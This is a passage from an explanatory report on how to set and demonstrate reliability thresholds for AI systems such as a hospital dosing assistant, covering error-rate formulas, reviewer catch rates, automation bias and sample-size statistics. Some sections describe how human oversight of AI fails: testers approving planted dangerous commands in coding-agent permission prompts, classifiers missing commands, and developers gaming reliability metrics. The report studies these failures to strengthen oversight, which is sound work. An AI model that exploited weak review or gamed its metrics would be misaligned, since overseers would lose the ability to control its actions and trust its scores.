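Britain's HSE has a more flexible scheme. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes three regions of risk. Some risks are unacceptable, some are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable. Under such a scheme, meeting $T$ wouldn't be enough. If a cheap dose cap would reduce deployment A's harms from half a harm a year to a quarter, the hospital would have to install it.

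HSE also consulted the public on a draft of *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the document that sets out its approach, and received over 150 responses. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* likewise tells officials to involve the public as well as weighing costs and benefits. Patients have a strong claim to be involved here, because they bear the risk while the hospital saves the pharmacist's time. At the least, the hospital should fix $T$ before testing anything, and should publish the value.

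The values of $L$ and $B$ are just as open to dispute. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how much a patient minds harm from treatment relative to harm from the disease. With this term, a patient who minds harm from treatment twice as much needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment. They also note that doctors have made little use of the original model because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones they use in practice.

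### Human error as the baseline

The hospital could instead ask whether the assistant does better than its staff. Suppose that, without the assistant, staff get 2% of doses wrong, 5% of those errors are serious, and nobody checks the doses. Staff would then cause ten serious harms a year. Deployment C would cause five, which fails the absolute limit of one but spares five patients a year. Refusing the deployment because it exceeds that limit would be hard to justify to those patients.

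The comparison depends on the human error rate, which is not well known. The review *Understanding Medication Errors in Intensive Care Settings and Operating Rooms* gives rates from 1.32% to 31.7% for intensive care. The assistant's 1% error rate is below that range, but many of the human errors happen while staff are preparing and giving drugs, and the assistant only calculates doses.

People also tend to hold AI to a stricter standard. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports an informal poll in which 44 staff at a Danish radiology department accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from people reading knee scans and 6.8% from AI. The Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a cancer than of an AI that did. But *The acceptability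 to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* reports that patients with macular disease, an eye condition, cared mostly about the error rate and about having a second reader, and much less about whether a person or an AI decided.

Some of this strictness is reasonable. Two of the Swedish women pointed out that one radiologist can miss only a few cancers in a day, whereas an AI's mistakes are systematic. Other preferences don't fit the formula well. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% of respondents wanted AI to beat the average specialist at screening for disease, and 80.1% wanted this when it supported a specialist's diagnosis. A specialist who reviews the output can catch errors, so the formula would allow more errors in diagnostic support. Perhaps the respondents saw no point in taking advice from something worse than themselves.

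The bigger problem with the human baseline is that unaided staff may be the wrong comparison. The hospital could also choose deployment A, which would cause half a serious harm a year. Deployment C would cause four and a half more than A but save the pharmacist's time. C is an improvement only where no attentive pharmacist is available, such as on night shifts in a small hospital. The fairest baseline is the best alternative the hospital could run, for the same patients and with the same definition of an error.

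### When waiting does harm

The error-rate formula counts harm from wrong doses but none from late ones. Suppose that waiting for the pharmacist seriously harms one patient in 2,000. That is five patients a year, so deployment A would cause 5.5 serious harms in total and deployment C only five. Deployment A would also miss the target of one however accurate the assistant became. If $d$ is the share of cases in which waiting does serious harm, the formula becomes

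$$e = \frac{T/N - d}{s \times (1 - c)}$$

and when $d$ is larger than $T/N$, no error rate is low enough. In this example the two deployments do equal harm when waiting hurts about one patient in 2,200. The hospital would have to measure the delay, because a pharmacist who answers within a minute and one who answers within an hour could have the same catch rate.

The single-case rule can account for delay through $B$, the gain from acting now rather than later. If urgency makes $B$ ten times as large, a threshold of 99% falls to 91%. Doctors reason this way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy.

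For an agent that works in steps, waiting to ask for help can also be the riskier choice. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that an agent that carries on may learn whether it needs help, but may also do something irreversible first. Asking is most useful before the agent takes an irreversible step.

### Losses that an average hides

Suppose deployment A causes an average of one serious harm every two years, each in a separate accident. Deployment B has a one in a thousand chance each year of a faulty update that seriously harms 500 patients at once, and otherwise causes no serious harm. Both have an expected 0.5 serious harms a year, and both meet the target. But in the worst 1% of years, A harms about three patients on average and B harms 50.

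That last figure, the average loss in the worst share of outcomes, is called conditional value at risk. *READY or Not* lets a hospital set a limit on this figure, or on the probability of a specified severe event, in addition to the reliability target. The limit is optional, but it should probably be required for any system that many wards share, since a single fault can reach all of them.

Averages also work badly when a loss is permanent. A trading agent might have a positive expected profit every year but also a 1% annual risk of bankrupting the bank. Over 50 years, the chance of bankruptcy is about 40%, and the bank could not earn back the loss in later years because it would no longer be trading.

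The cost-ratio rule also works poorly at this end of the scale. If the loss is a million times the gain, the system's confidence must be above 99.9999%, and nobody can check a model's confidence that precisely. The result then depends almost entirely on a guess. The pass-or-fail floors that Hsu and colleagues propose avoid this calculation.

Floors have drawbacks too, and irreversibility alone doesn't justify one. No injection can be undone, and a hospital that refused all irreversible actions would have to stop treating people. Medicine can use averages for single doses because one patient's bad reaction doesn't usually cause another's. The case for a floor is strongest where one fault can harm many people before anyone notices. To limit such losses, the hospital could install each update on two or three pumps first and wait a week before installing it on the rest.

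## How much credit to give a human reviewer

If a pharmacist catches nine in ten serious errors, the error-rate formula allows the assistant to be wrong ten times as often as it could be with nobody checking. The nine in ten is an invented figure, and researchers who have measured how often people stop a machine's mistakes have mostly found lower rates, although few studied people doing their ordinary jobs.

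### Doctors given wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced ones fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These percentages don't carry over to a hospital ward, because the AI product didn't exist and its suggestions were wrong far more often than the dosing assistant's. But those frequent errors also gave the radiologists far more reason to become suspicious than the pharmacist will have.

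Language models have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since the advice on the other three cases was sound, the loss on the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large. Using the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* puts the share of doctors who used it at about 70%.

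In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a catch rate. They had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI assistant's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the assistant. When a physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. This figure overstates the catch rate because it leaves out the questions that both had got wrong.

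Reviewers can also overrule good advice, as well as catch errors. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes several later medical trials that fit that pattern, in which a language model helped doctors, but doctors and the model together didn't reliably beat the model alone.

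The error-rate formula does not count errors the reviewer introduces. Suppose the pharmacist in deployment A catches nine in ten serious errors but also replaces 1% of the assistant's correct doses with wrong ones, and 5% of those are serious. That adds about five serious harms a year to the 0.5 a year from errors the pharmacist misses, making deployment A slightly worse than the unattended pump.

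Some evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. In a randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, so the doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But this comparison only measures copying, and a doctor who never copies can still miss an error.

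### Users who approve an agent's commands

Coding agents provide much more data, because their users may approve actions all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

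If the hospital's pharmacist did no better than the average tester, the highest acceptable error rate would be 0.23%, barely above the 0.2% for a pump with no reviewer.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier. The testers also had no code of their own to protect, but real users don't seem much more careful. They approve 97% of permission prompts, and by June 2026 almost half of the agent's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

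Users also delegate more to AI agents as they gain experience. In an earlier Anthropic study, summarised by jc-aiwiki, the use of automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with at least 750. The Greek Courier's reprint of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), points out that the default was to ask every time, so some of the rise may come from people changing a setting they disliked. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work well for code, where a user can usually undo the last few minutes of work, but it would work badly for an infusion pump, because the patient would have received the drug by the time a nurse noticed the problem.

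### Why reviewers miss errors

In the running example, the assistant handles about 27 cases a day. It makes a wrong proposal roughly every four days and a seriously wrong one every ten weeks. If five pharmacists share the work, each encounters about one serious error a year. A pharmacist who approved everything without reading it would be right 99% of the time and would rarely hear about the exceptions. The testers' decline over a session fits this explanation, although they may also have been getting tired.

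HSE's typical figure of one missed action in ten, which a chemical plant may use for its operators, doesn't transfer to approvals. Those operators are responding to an alarm, so they know something is wrong. A reviewer sees a wrong dose on the same screen as the right ones, with nothing to distinguish it.

Time matters too, though the case for this rests mostly on arithmetic and common sense, since none of these experiments varied the time available. If a proper check takes two minutes, checking 27 doses takes just under an hour. At 100,000 cases a year, the checks would take nine hours a day, and the hospital would have to hire someone or accept quicker checks. Time pressure is likely to make errors from biased AI advice worse, according to an editorial that accompanied a study of such advice in diagnosis, as reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

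A reviewer also needs something to check the answer against. If the screen shows only the dose and the assistant's reasons, the pharmacist can tell whether the two agree, but not whether the assistant misread the chart. More explanation from the system that gave the answer doesn't reliably help. In that study of biased advice, clinicians were right 61.7% of the time without an explanation of the model's prediction and 63.9% with one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations can occasionally increase their trust in a wrong answer.

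Finally, some errors look right. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether each source supported the assistant's answer. When the answer was wrong and no source seemed to support it, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases. When a source did seem to support it, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the answer convincing may have judged the source more generously. Still, the same physicians' catch rate varied greatly with how convincing the error looked, so a catch rate depends on the kind of error as well as the reviewer.

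### How a better model can weaken its own review

Suppose the vendor halves the assistant's error rate to 0.5%, and the pharmacists, who now see half as many mistakes, become less vigilant and catch only 70% of serious errors instead of 90%. Serious harms would rise from 0.5 a year to 0.75. Halving the error rate reduces harm only if the pharmacists still catch more than 80% of serious errors. At 80%, the share they miss has doubled from 10% to 20%, which cancels the improvement.

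The catch rate can also fall when the pharmacists are as careful as ever. Suppose four of the assistant's five serious errors each year are obvious, such as a dose ten times too high, and the pharmacists catch all of them. The fifth is subtle and they catch it half the time, so their catch rate is 90%. A new version then eliminates the four obvious errors. The model now makes 80% fewer serious errors, but the catch rate drops to 50% and patients suffer as much harm as before, because the pharmacists were already stopping every error the update fixed. A hospital that kept using the old catch rate would expect 0.1 serious harms a year, but the actual average would be 0.5.

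This effect has a limit. If the assistant became ten times more accurate across the board, deployment A would cause at most the original 0.5 serious harms a year, even if the pharmacists stopped reviewing altogether. A hospital should therefore be suspicious mainly of small improvements in the model.

### Errors that coincide

Multiplying the model's error rate by the reviewer's usual error rate gives the share of cases that both get wrong only if their errors are independent. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) illustrate the problem in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* with an invented audit of 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 8% of them, the model alone in 6%, and both in 1.5%, so the clinician is wrong in 9.5% overall and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), less than half the 1.5% in the audit.

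For the hospital, the catch rate depends on how the clinician does on the cases the model gets wrong. In this audit the clinician is also wrong in a fifth of the model's errors (1.5 out of 7.5), so the catch rate can't be expected to exceed 0.8, even though the clinician is right 90.5% of the time overall. Using 0.8 instead of 0.905 would lower the highest acceptable error rate in deployment A from 2.1% to 1%, which would leave the assistant no margin.

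In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or 5%, compared with 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked. It seems that the commands the classifier found hard to recognise were also hard for people. Anyone who added an average tester behind the classifier and counted on a 13.6% catch rate would expect more than twice the actual benefit.

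Amoei and colleagues recall a 1986 experiment in which independently written versions of the same program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others. A language model trained on medical texts may also have learned the habits of thought that mislead doctors. However, in a comparison on 2,133 written cases, doctors' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another, which suggests that a doctor is a more useful check on a model than a second model would be.

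Letting the reviewer and the model see each other's answers can remove whatever independence they had. In a later analysis of 58 cases from one randomised trial, a model reproduced all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgment before the model's answer appears. This should help, though the physicians in Chanda's study did that and still abandoned many correct answers. It also uses up most of the time the assistant was supposed to save, so doing it for a random sample of doses may be more realistic.

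Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital measure the overlap in errors on its own cases before it adopts a model, and reject the model if joint errors exceed, say, 1.2 times the independent rate. Showing that a model meets this limit takes many cases. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were independent of the reviewer's would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

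### Whether reviewers keep their skill

A pharmacist who rarely works out a dose may get worse at it, so a catch rate measured in the first month could be too high by the third year. The evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the tool and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational and didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and the patients before and after differed somewhat.

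A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change wasn't significant after adjustment.

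Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any skill loss may therefore fade after doctors stop using the tool. A pharmacist who reviews the assistant's doses every day is in the same position as the Polish doctors. Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established remedy for this kind of skill loss.

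### Measuring a catch rate

The most direct way to measure how many errors a reviewer catches is to plant some. The hospital inserts wrong doses into the pharmacists' queue, and software keeps any that they approve from reaching a patient. If pharmacists catch 45 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. The 1% model needs a catch rate of at least 80% to meet the hospital's target, so 50 planted doses are slightly too few to establish that it does. With 90 caught out of 100, the interval starts at about 83%, which is above the required rate.

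The planted errors have to resemble the assistant's real ones, and the best source for them is the assistant's own record of mistakes. Tenfold overdoses are easy to spot, so planting them would overstate how many real errors the pharmacists catch. Planting 100 errors among 10,000 cases also doubles the number that pharmacists encounter, which may make them more alert. If the hospital keeps planting errors permanently, it keeps any gain in alertness, and the measured rate describes the conditions under which the pharmacists actually work. Hsu and colleagues warn that such tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. A pharmacist who expects to be disciplined for a miss has a reason to reject anything unusual, including correct doses.

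Approval logs are easier to collect but less informative. Nobody can check a dose in two seconds, so a large share of two-second approvals is good evidence that pharmacists are approving by reflex. A long delay is little evidence of a careful check, because the pharmacist may have been on the phone. The hospital should look at the whole distribution of approval times, since a few slow approvals can raise the average enough to hide many fast ones.

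Edit and rejection rates can only be interpreted alongside the model's error rate. A perfect pharmacist reviewing the dosing assistant would reject only 1% of its doses, which is lower than the 3% rejection rate for coding prompts. Comparing the number of edits and rejections with the number of errors does put an upper limit on the share of errors caught. If pharmacists changed or rejected 20 doses in a year when the assistant made about 100 errors, they caught at most about 20% of the errors. The log alone isn't enough to tell whether they caught all five serious ones.

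Hsu and colleagues also recommend having someone grade a sample of the reviews, and checking that the screen shows exactly what the action will affect and its possible consequences. They list as an open question whether reviewers who do well on planted errors also respond well to unusual cases in real operations.

### When approval becomes a reflex

Under the Agent Reliability Profile, reflexive approval moves a deployment from T2 to T3. The bank then has to test the handoff, instead of testing whether reviewers catch planted errors as it would at T2. This includes testing whether the system asks for help at the right moments, how long the person takes to respond and regain competent control, and what the system does in the meantime.

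The evidence for T2 has to come from the deployment's own approval logs, so an independent assessor can't replace it with a laboratory test. A bank that wants to stay at T2 may need to force reviewers to engage when certain hazards arise. A hospital could do this by requiring the pharmacist to type in the patient's weight before approving a drug that raises blood pressure.

The rule's main gap is that it has no numbers. Hsu and colleagues say the link between log patterns and tiers needs field testing, and that the minimum standard may differ between professions. Until somebody does that work, two banks could read the same log and choose different tiers.

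T3 is arguably too generous for deployment B. A T3 system requests help when its confidence is low, but the dosing assistant proposes a dose every time. Deployment B therefore has neither a working review nor a working handoff. If the hospital can't say who or what takes over when the assistant fails, the deployment is closer to U, the status for deployments with an unspecified fallback.

### Where checking is cheap

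Review can still work well for programmers. A developer can run a set of tests on an agent's code in a minute, and even a tired person will notice a failed test. People also seem to engage more with decisions that are less frequent and more important. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests, although they probably reject some plans because they changed their minds, not because the plan was wrong. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its data if people review a few such changes carefully rather than hundreds by habit.

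The reply holds for work that people can test before it takes effect. It doesn't cover the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, which were also part of coding, because a user can't safely run a command to find out whether it deletes the database. Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to test for.

Software can often do checks that are quick and dependable. If the pharmacist mainly compares the dose with a limit based on weight, a short program will do that every time, and the hospital should credit the program. The pharmacist can then spend the time on information the program doesn't have, such as that the patient is about to go into surgery.

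A hospital can also give its reviewers fewer and better-chosen cases. Suppose the tenth of proposals the assistant is least confident in contains 80% of its serious errors, and a pharmacist with more time for each case catches 90% of those. The pharmacist then catches 72% of all serious errors, compared with the 50% assumed for deployment B, while reviewing a tenth as many proposals. This depends on the assistant's confidence scores ranking cases well, and nobody checks the other nine tenths.

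### When to treat advice as action

The safest default is to assume a catch rate of zero until someone has measured it, and then to use the lower end of the confidence interval. Under this rule, the hospital would hold deployment A to the same 0.2% limit as the pump until it had tested the pharmacists with planted errors, and could then loosen the limit according to how many they caught. The hospital should measure the catch rate again after any change to the model, the workload or the screen.

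A reviewer's approval is a formality, and deserves no credit even before a test, if the reviewer has no source of information apart from the assistant, no time to consult one, or no authority to say no. In that case, the hospital can keep the pharmacist, who will still catch an occasional error, but it needs to get most of its protection from something else, such as a dose cap.

A patient asking a chatbot for an antibiotic dose is a harder case. The patient decides whether to take the drug, so the deployment is advisory by definition. But few patients could recognise a wrong dose, so the catch rate is probably closer to deployment C's than to deployment A's.

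## Showing that a system meets its threshold

Under the error-rate formula, the dosing assistant can be wrong in at most 2% of cases in deployment A, 0.4% in B and 0.2% in C. The hospital can't observe the assistant's true error rate, so it has to test a sample of cases and work out which error rates the results make implausible.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the assistant gets a share $p$ of all cases wrong, and the hospital tests it on $n$ independent cases. The chance that it makes no errors is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that could plausibly produce a perfect result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

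$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system makes no errors in $n$ independent cases, its error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A system with an error rate of $3/n$ or higher would pass such a test at most one time in 20. Showing that a system meets the limits for deployments A, B and C therefore takes 150, 750 and 1,500 cases without an error.

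The rule is common in medicine. Drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody had during a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also works for subgroups. The limit for a subgroup is often high. If 30 of the hospital's 1,500 test cases are children on dialysis and the assistant gets all 30 right, its error rate for them could still be nearly 10%.

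Requiring a perfect score would also often reject a system that is good enough. The assistant's true error rate is 1%, which is low enough for deployment A, but it would get through 150 cases without an error only 22% of the time. The hospital would do better to test more cases and allow some errors. For example, ten errors in 1,000 cases would put the rate below about 1.7% with 95% confidence. The table shows three tests for deployment A. A model with a 2% error rate would pass any given one of them no more than 5% of the time.

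| Test cases | Most errors allowed | Chance that the 1% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 98% |

The hospital also has to count every attempt. If a vendor's model is wrong 2% of the time and takes the 150-case test ten times, with new cases each time, it has a 39% chance of passing at least once. If the hospital saw only the successful attempt, it couldn't tell that there had been others.

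These figures are correct only if the grader notices every error. When a study reports that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the hospital's grader spots only half of the wrong doses, finding no errors in 1,500 cases shows only that the error rate is below 0.4%, and that limit is too high for the pump.

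### Testing for serious errors

The hospital cares most about serious errors, which it limits to 0.1% of cases in deployment A and 0.01% in C. Showing that the assistant meets these limits takes far more testing. If it made five serious errors in 10,000 test cases, the number expected from its true rate, the upper confidence limit on its serious error rate would be 0.105%, so even a test of that size would narrowly fail to show that it was fit for deployment A.

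For deployment C, the hospital would need 30,000 cases without a serious error to show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. It sees that many patients in three years, and a pharmacist would need 1,000 hours to check the doses at two minutes a case. An assistant that made serious errors at half the allowed rate would still fail this test 78% of the time.

The hospital can test fewer cases if it knows which patients are at risk. If serious errors occur only among the frailest tenth of patients, the limit for that group is 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 of their cases would be enough. But if serious errors can also occur among the other nine tenths, this test would miss them.

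### Rates too low to test

Aircraft designers faced this problem long before language models, because they want some failures to be so rare that no test could confirm the rate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and it would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

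Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered a shortcut in which programmers fix each bug as they find it, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experiment, the probability of failure on an input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. On that trend, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because the bugs that remain rarely cause failures.

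The dosing assistant is an easier case because it gets only about one patient an hour, and a computer can run old cases much faster. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with one input an hour, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need about 32 years to meet the same target. A thousand computers could share that work, but somebody must also decide whether each answer is right, which is the slow part for medical doses.

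Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a similar point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their own work from two decades earlier. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubts are now mainly about the simulation and the program that checks the answers. If the hospital's answer key is wrong in one case in 1,000, a perfect assistant will appear to make about 30 errors in 30,000 cases, so nobody could use that key to show that real errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000.

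Littlewood and Strigini disagree with engineers who conclude that software reliability can't be quantified and that developers should just follow good practice. They complain that even the users of IEC 61508 don't agree on what following its methods proves about a system's reliability. The limit to what testing can show depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required. Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea, which other writers have attributed to them, that this limit is fixed.

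Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, takes a similar middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all of them, and that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Testing is practical for only some of the hospital's limits. The hospital can test for a 2% error rate in a few weeks, but SIL 3, the level the reactor's shutdown system needed, would take at least 30 million failure-free hours on the scale for systems in continuous use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, even though the standard also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

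### What 271 million driverless miles show

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of trying to collect enough evidence on the road. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The United States then had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

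That distance is the minimum, and estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much more driving. The fleet would have to drive until it had been involved in about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The distance also depends on the required confidence. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% for components, and at that level 64 million miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and called for regulations that could change as evidence came in.

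By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the distance in the RAND calculation. But that calculation assumes no deaths, and Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a fatal crash. A motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car pulled into a parking lot, and the rider, who landed in front of another vehicle, died in hospital. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes crashes that were someone else's fault. With one death, the calculation requires about 435 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

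The evidence is strong for less severe outcomes. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Crashes with any injury were 82% rarer. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. The rate for all crashes varied by city, from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

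It would be surprising if cars that avoid so many serious injuries killed people more often than human drivers do. The hospital makes the same kind of inference when it multiplies the assistant's error rate by the share of errors that are serious. Both inferences depend on the ratio of severe to ordinary failures staying roughly the same, and a new kind of system might fail rarely but severely.

Waymo's figures also cover only surface streets in cities with little snow. They combine many versions of the software, so they describe the fleet's record over several years better than the current version's performance. To approve new software, Waymo instead tests each version against set criteria before release. It has also run its system through simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and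 82% when it replaced the other driver. How much this result shows depends mainly on how far we can trust the simulation, as Littlewood and Strigini would expect.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

An error rate measures only part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the most detailed attempt to measure the rest, using twelve metrics in four groups.

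| Group | Metrics | How they measure them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the result, the mix of actions, the order of actions, and the cost stay the same | Run each task five times |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change, or the user rewords the request | Introduce faults with a probability of 0.2, alter the formats, and paraphrase each request five ways |
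| Predictability | Calibration; whether confidence is higher on tasks the agent gets right; and the Brier score, which combines the two | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does | Have a language model check the record of each run |

An agent that succeeds on a share $\hat{p}$ of its attempts at a task scores $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ for consistency of results. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The metric is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

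The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that must browse the web and handle files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers.

Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration got noticeably better, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Most models already performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but many still did worse when someone reworded the request. The latest models handled rewording only modestly better.

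Consistency remained low. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do a task in more ways. But in the small sample in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, more accurate agents were more consistent, so the question remains open. On GAIA, models had not become noticeably better at distinguishing the tasks they got right from those they got wrong, and some of the newest were worse. This matters for any hospital that plans to send only the assistant's least confident doses to a pharmacist, because a model can be well calibrated overall and still send the wrong cases.

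Rabanser and colleagues average the first three groups into one reliability score but leave safety out and treat it as a hard constraint, much like the floors in an Agent Reliability Profile. If safety were averaged in, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a good score.

But their safety score has a milder version of the same problem. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity, where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a grave one. An agent that commits a grave violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs. A hospital should look at the grave violations separately.

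The study recommends that reliability requirements rise with autonomy, because a person who must approve the output first can catch errors. It suggests that an organisation could set minimum consistency and safety scores that an agent must reach before it moves from an isolated pilot to real use, but it doesn't propose numbers. The research on reviewers gives reason to check that they do catch errors before relaxing any requirements.

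The study's clearest limit is its small number of τ-bench tasks. The benchmark originally had 50 airline tasks, but 24 contained errors, such as wrong answers in the key. Removing those tasks made models look much better calibrated, since a model that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. An agent that broke no rules on the remaining 26 tasks could still break one on as many as 11% of similar tasks. Running each task five times shows how much the agent's behavior varies on those tasks, but adds little information about other tasks.

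Rabanser and colleagues also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and the language model they used to judge safety may have made mistakes. Where they could, they set the models to minimise random variation, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The study excludes deliberate attacks. The researchers warn that developers could optimise for the metrics without fixing the underlying failures, and that a good score does not guarantee safe behaviour.

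### What breaks the arithmetic

The rule of three depends on the test cases being independent. Suppose the hospital's 1,500 cases come from 150 patients with ten doses each. If the assistant misreads a patient's chart, it may get all ten wrong. When each patient contributes $m$ cases and the results for two cases from the same patient have a correlation of $\rho$, the test is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

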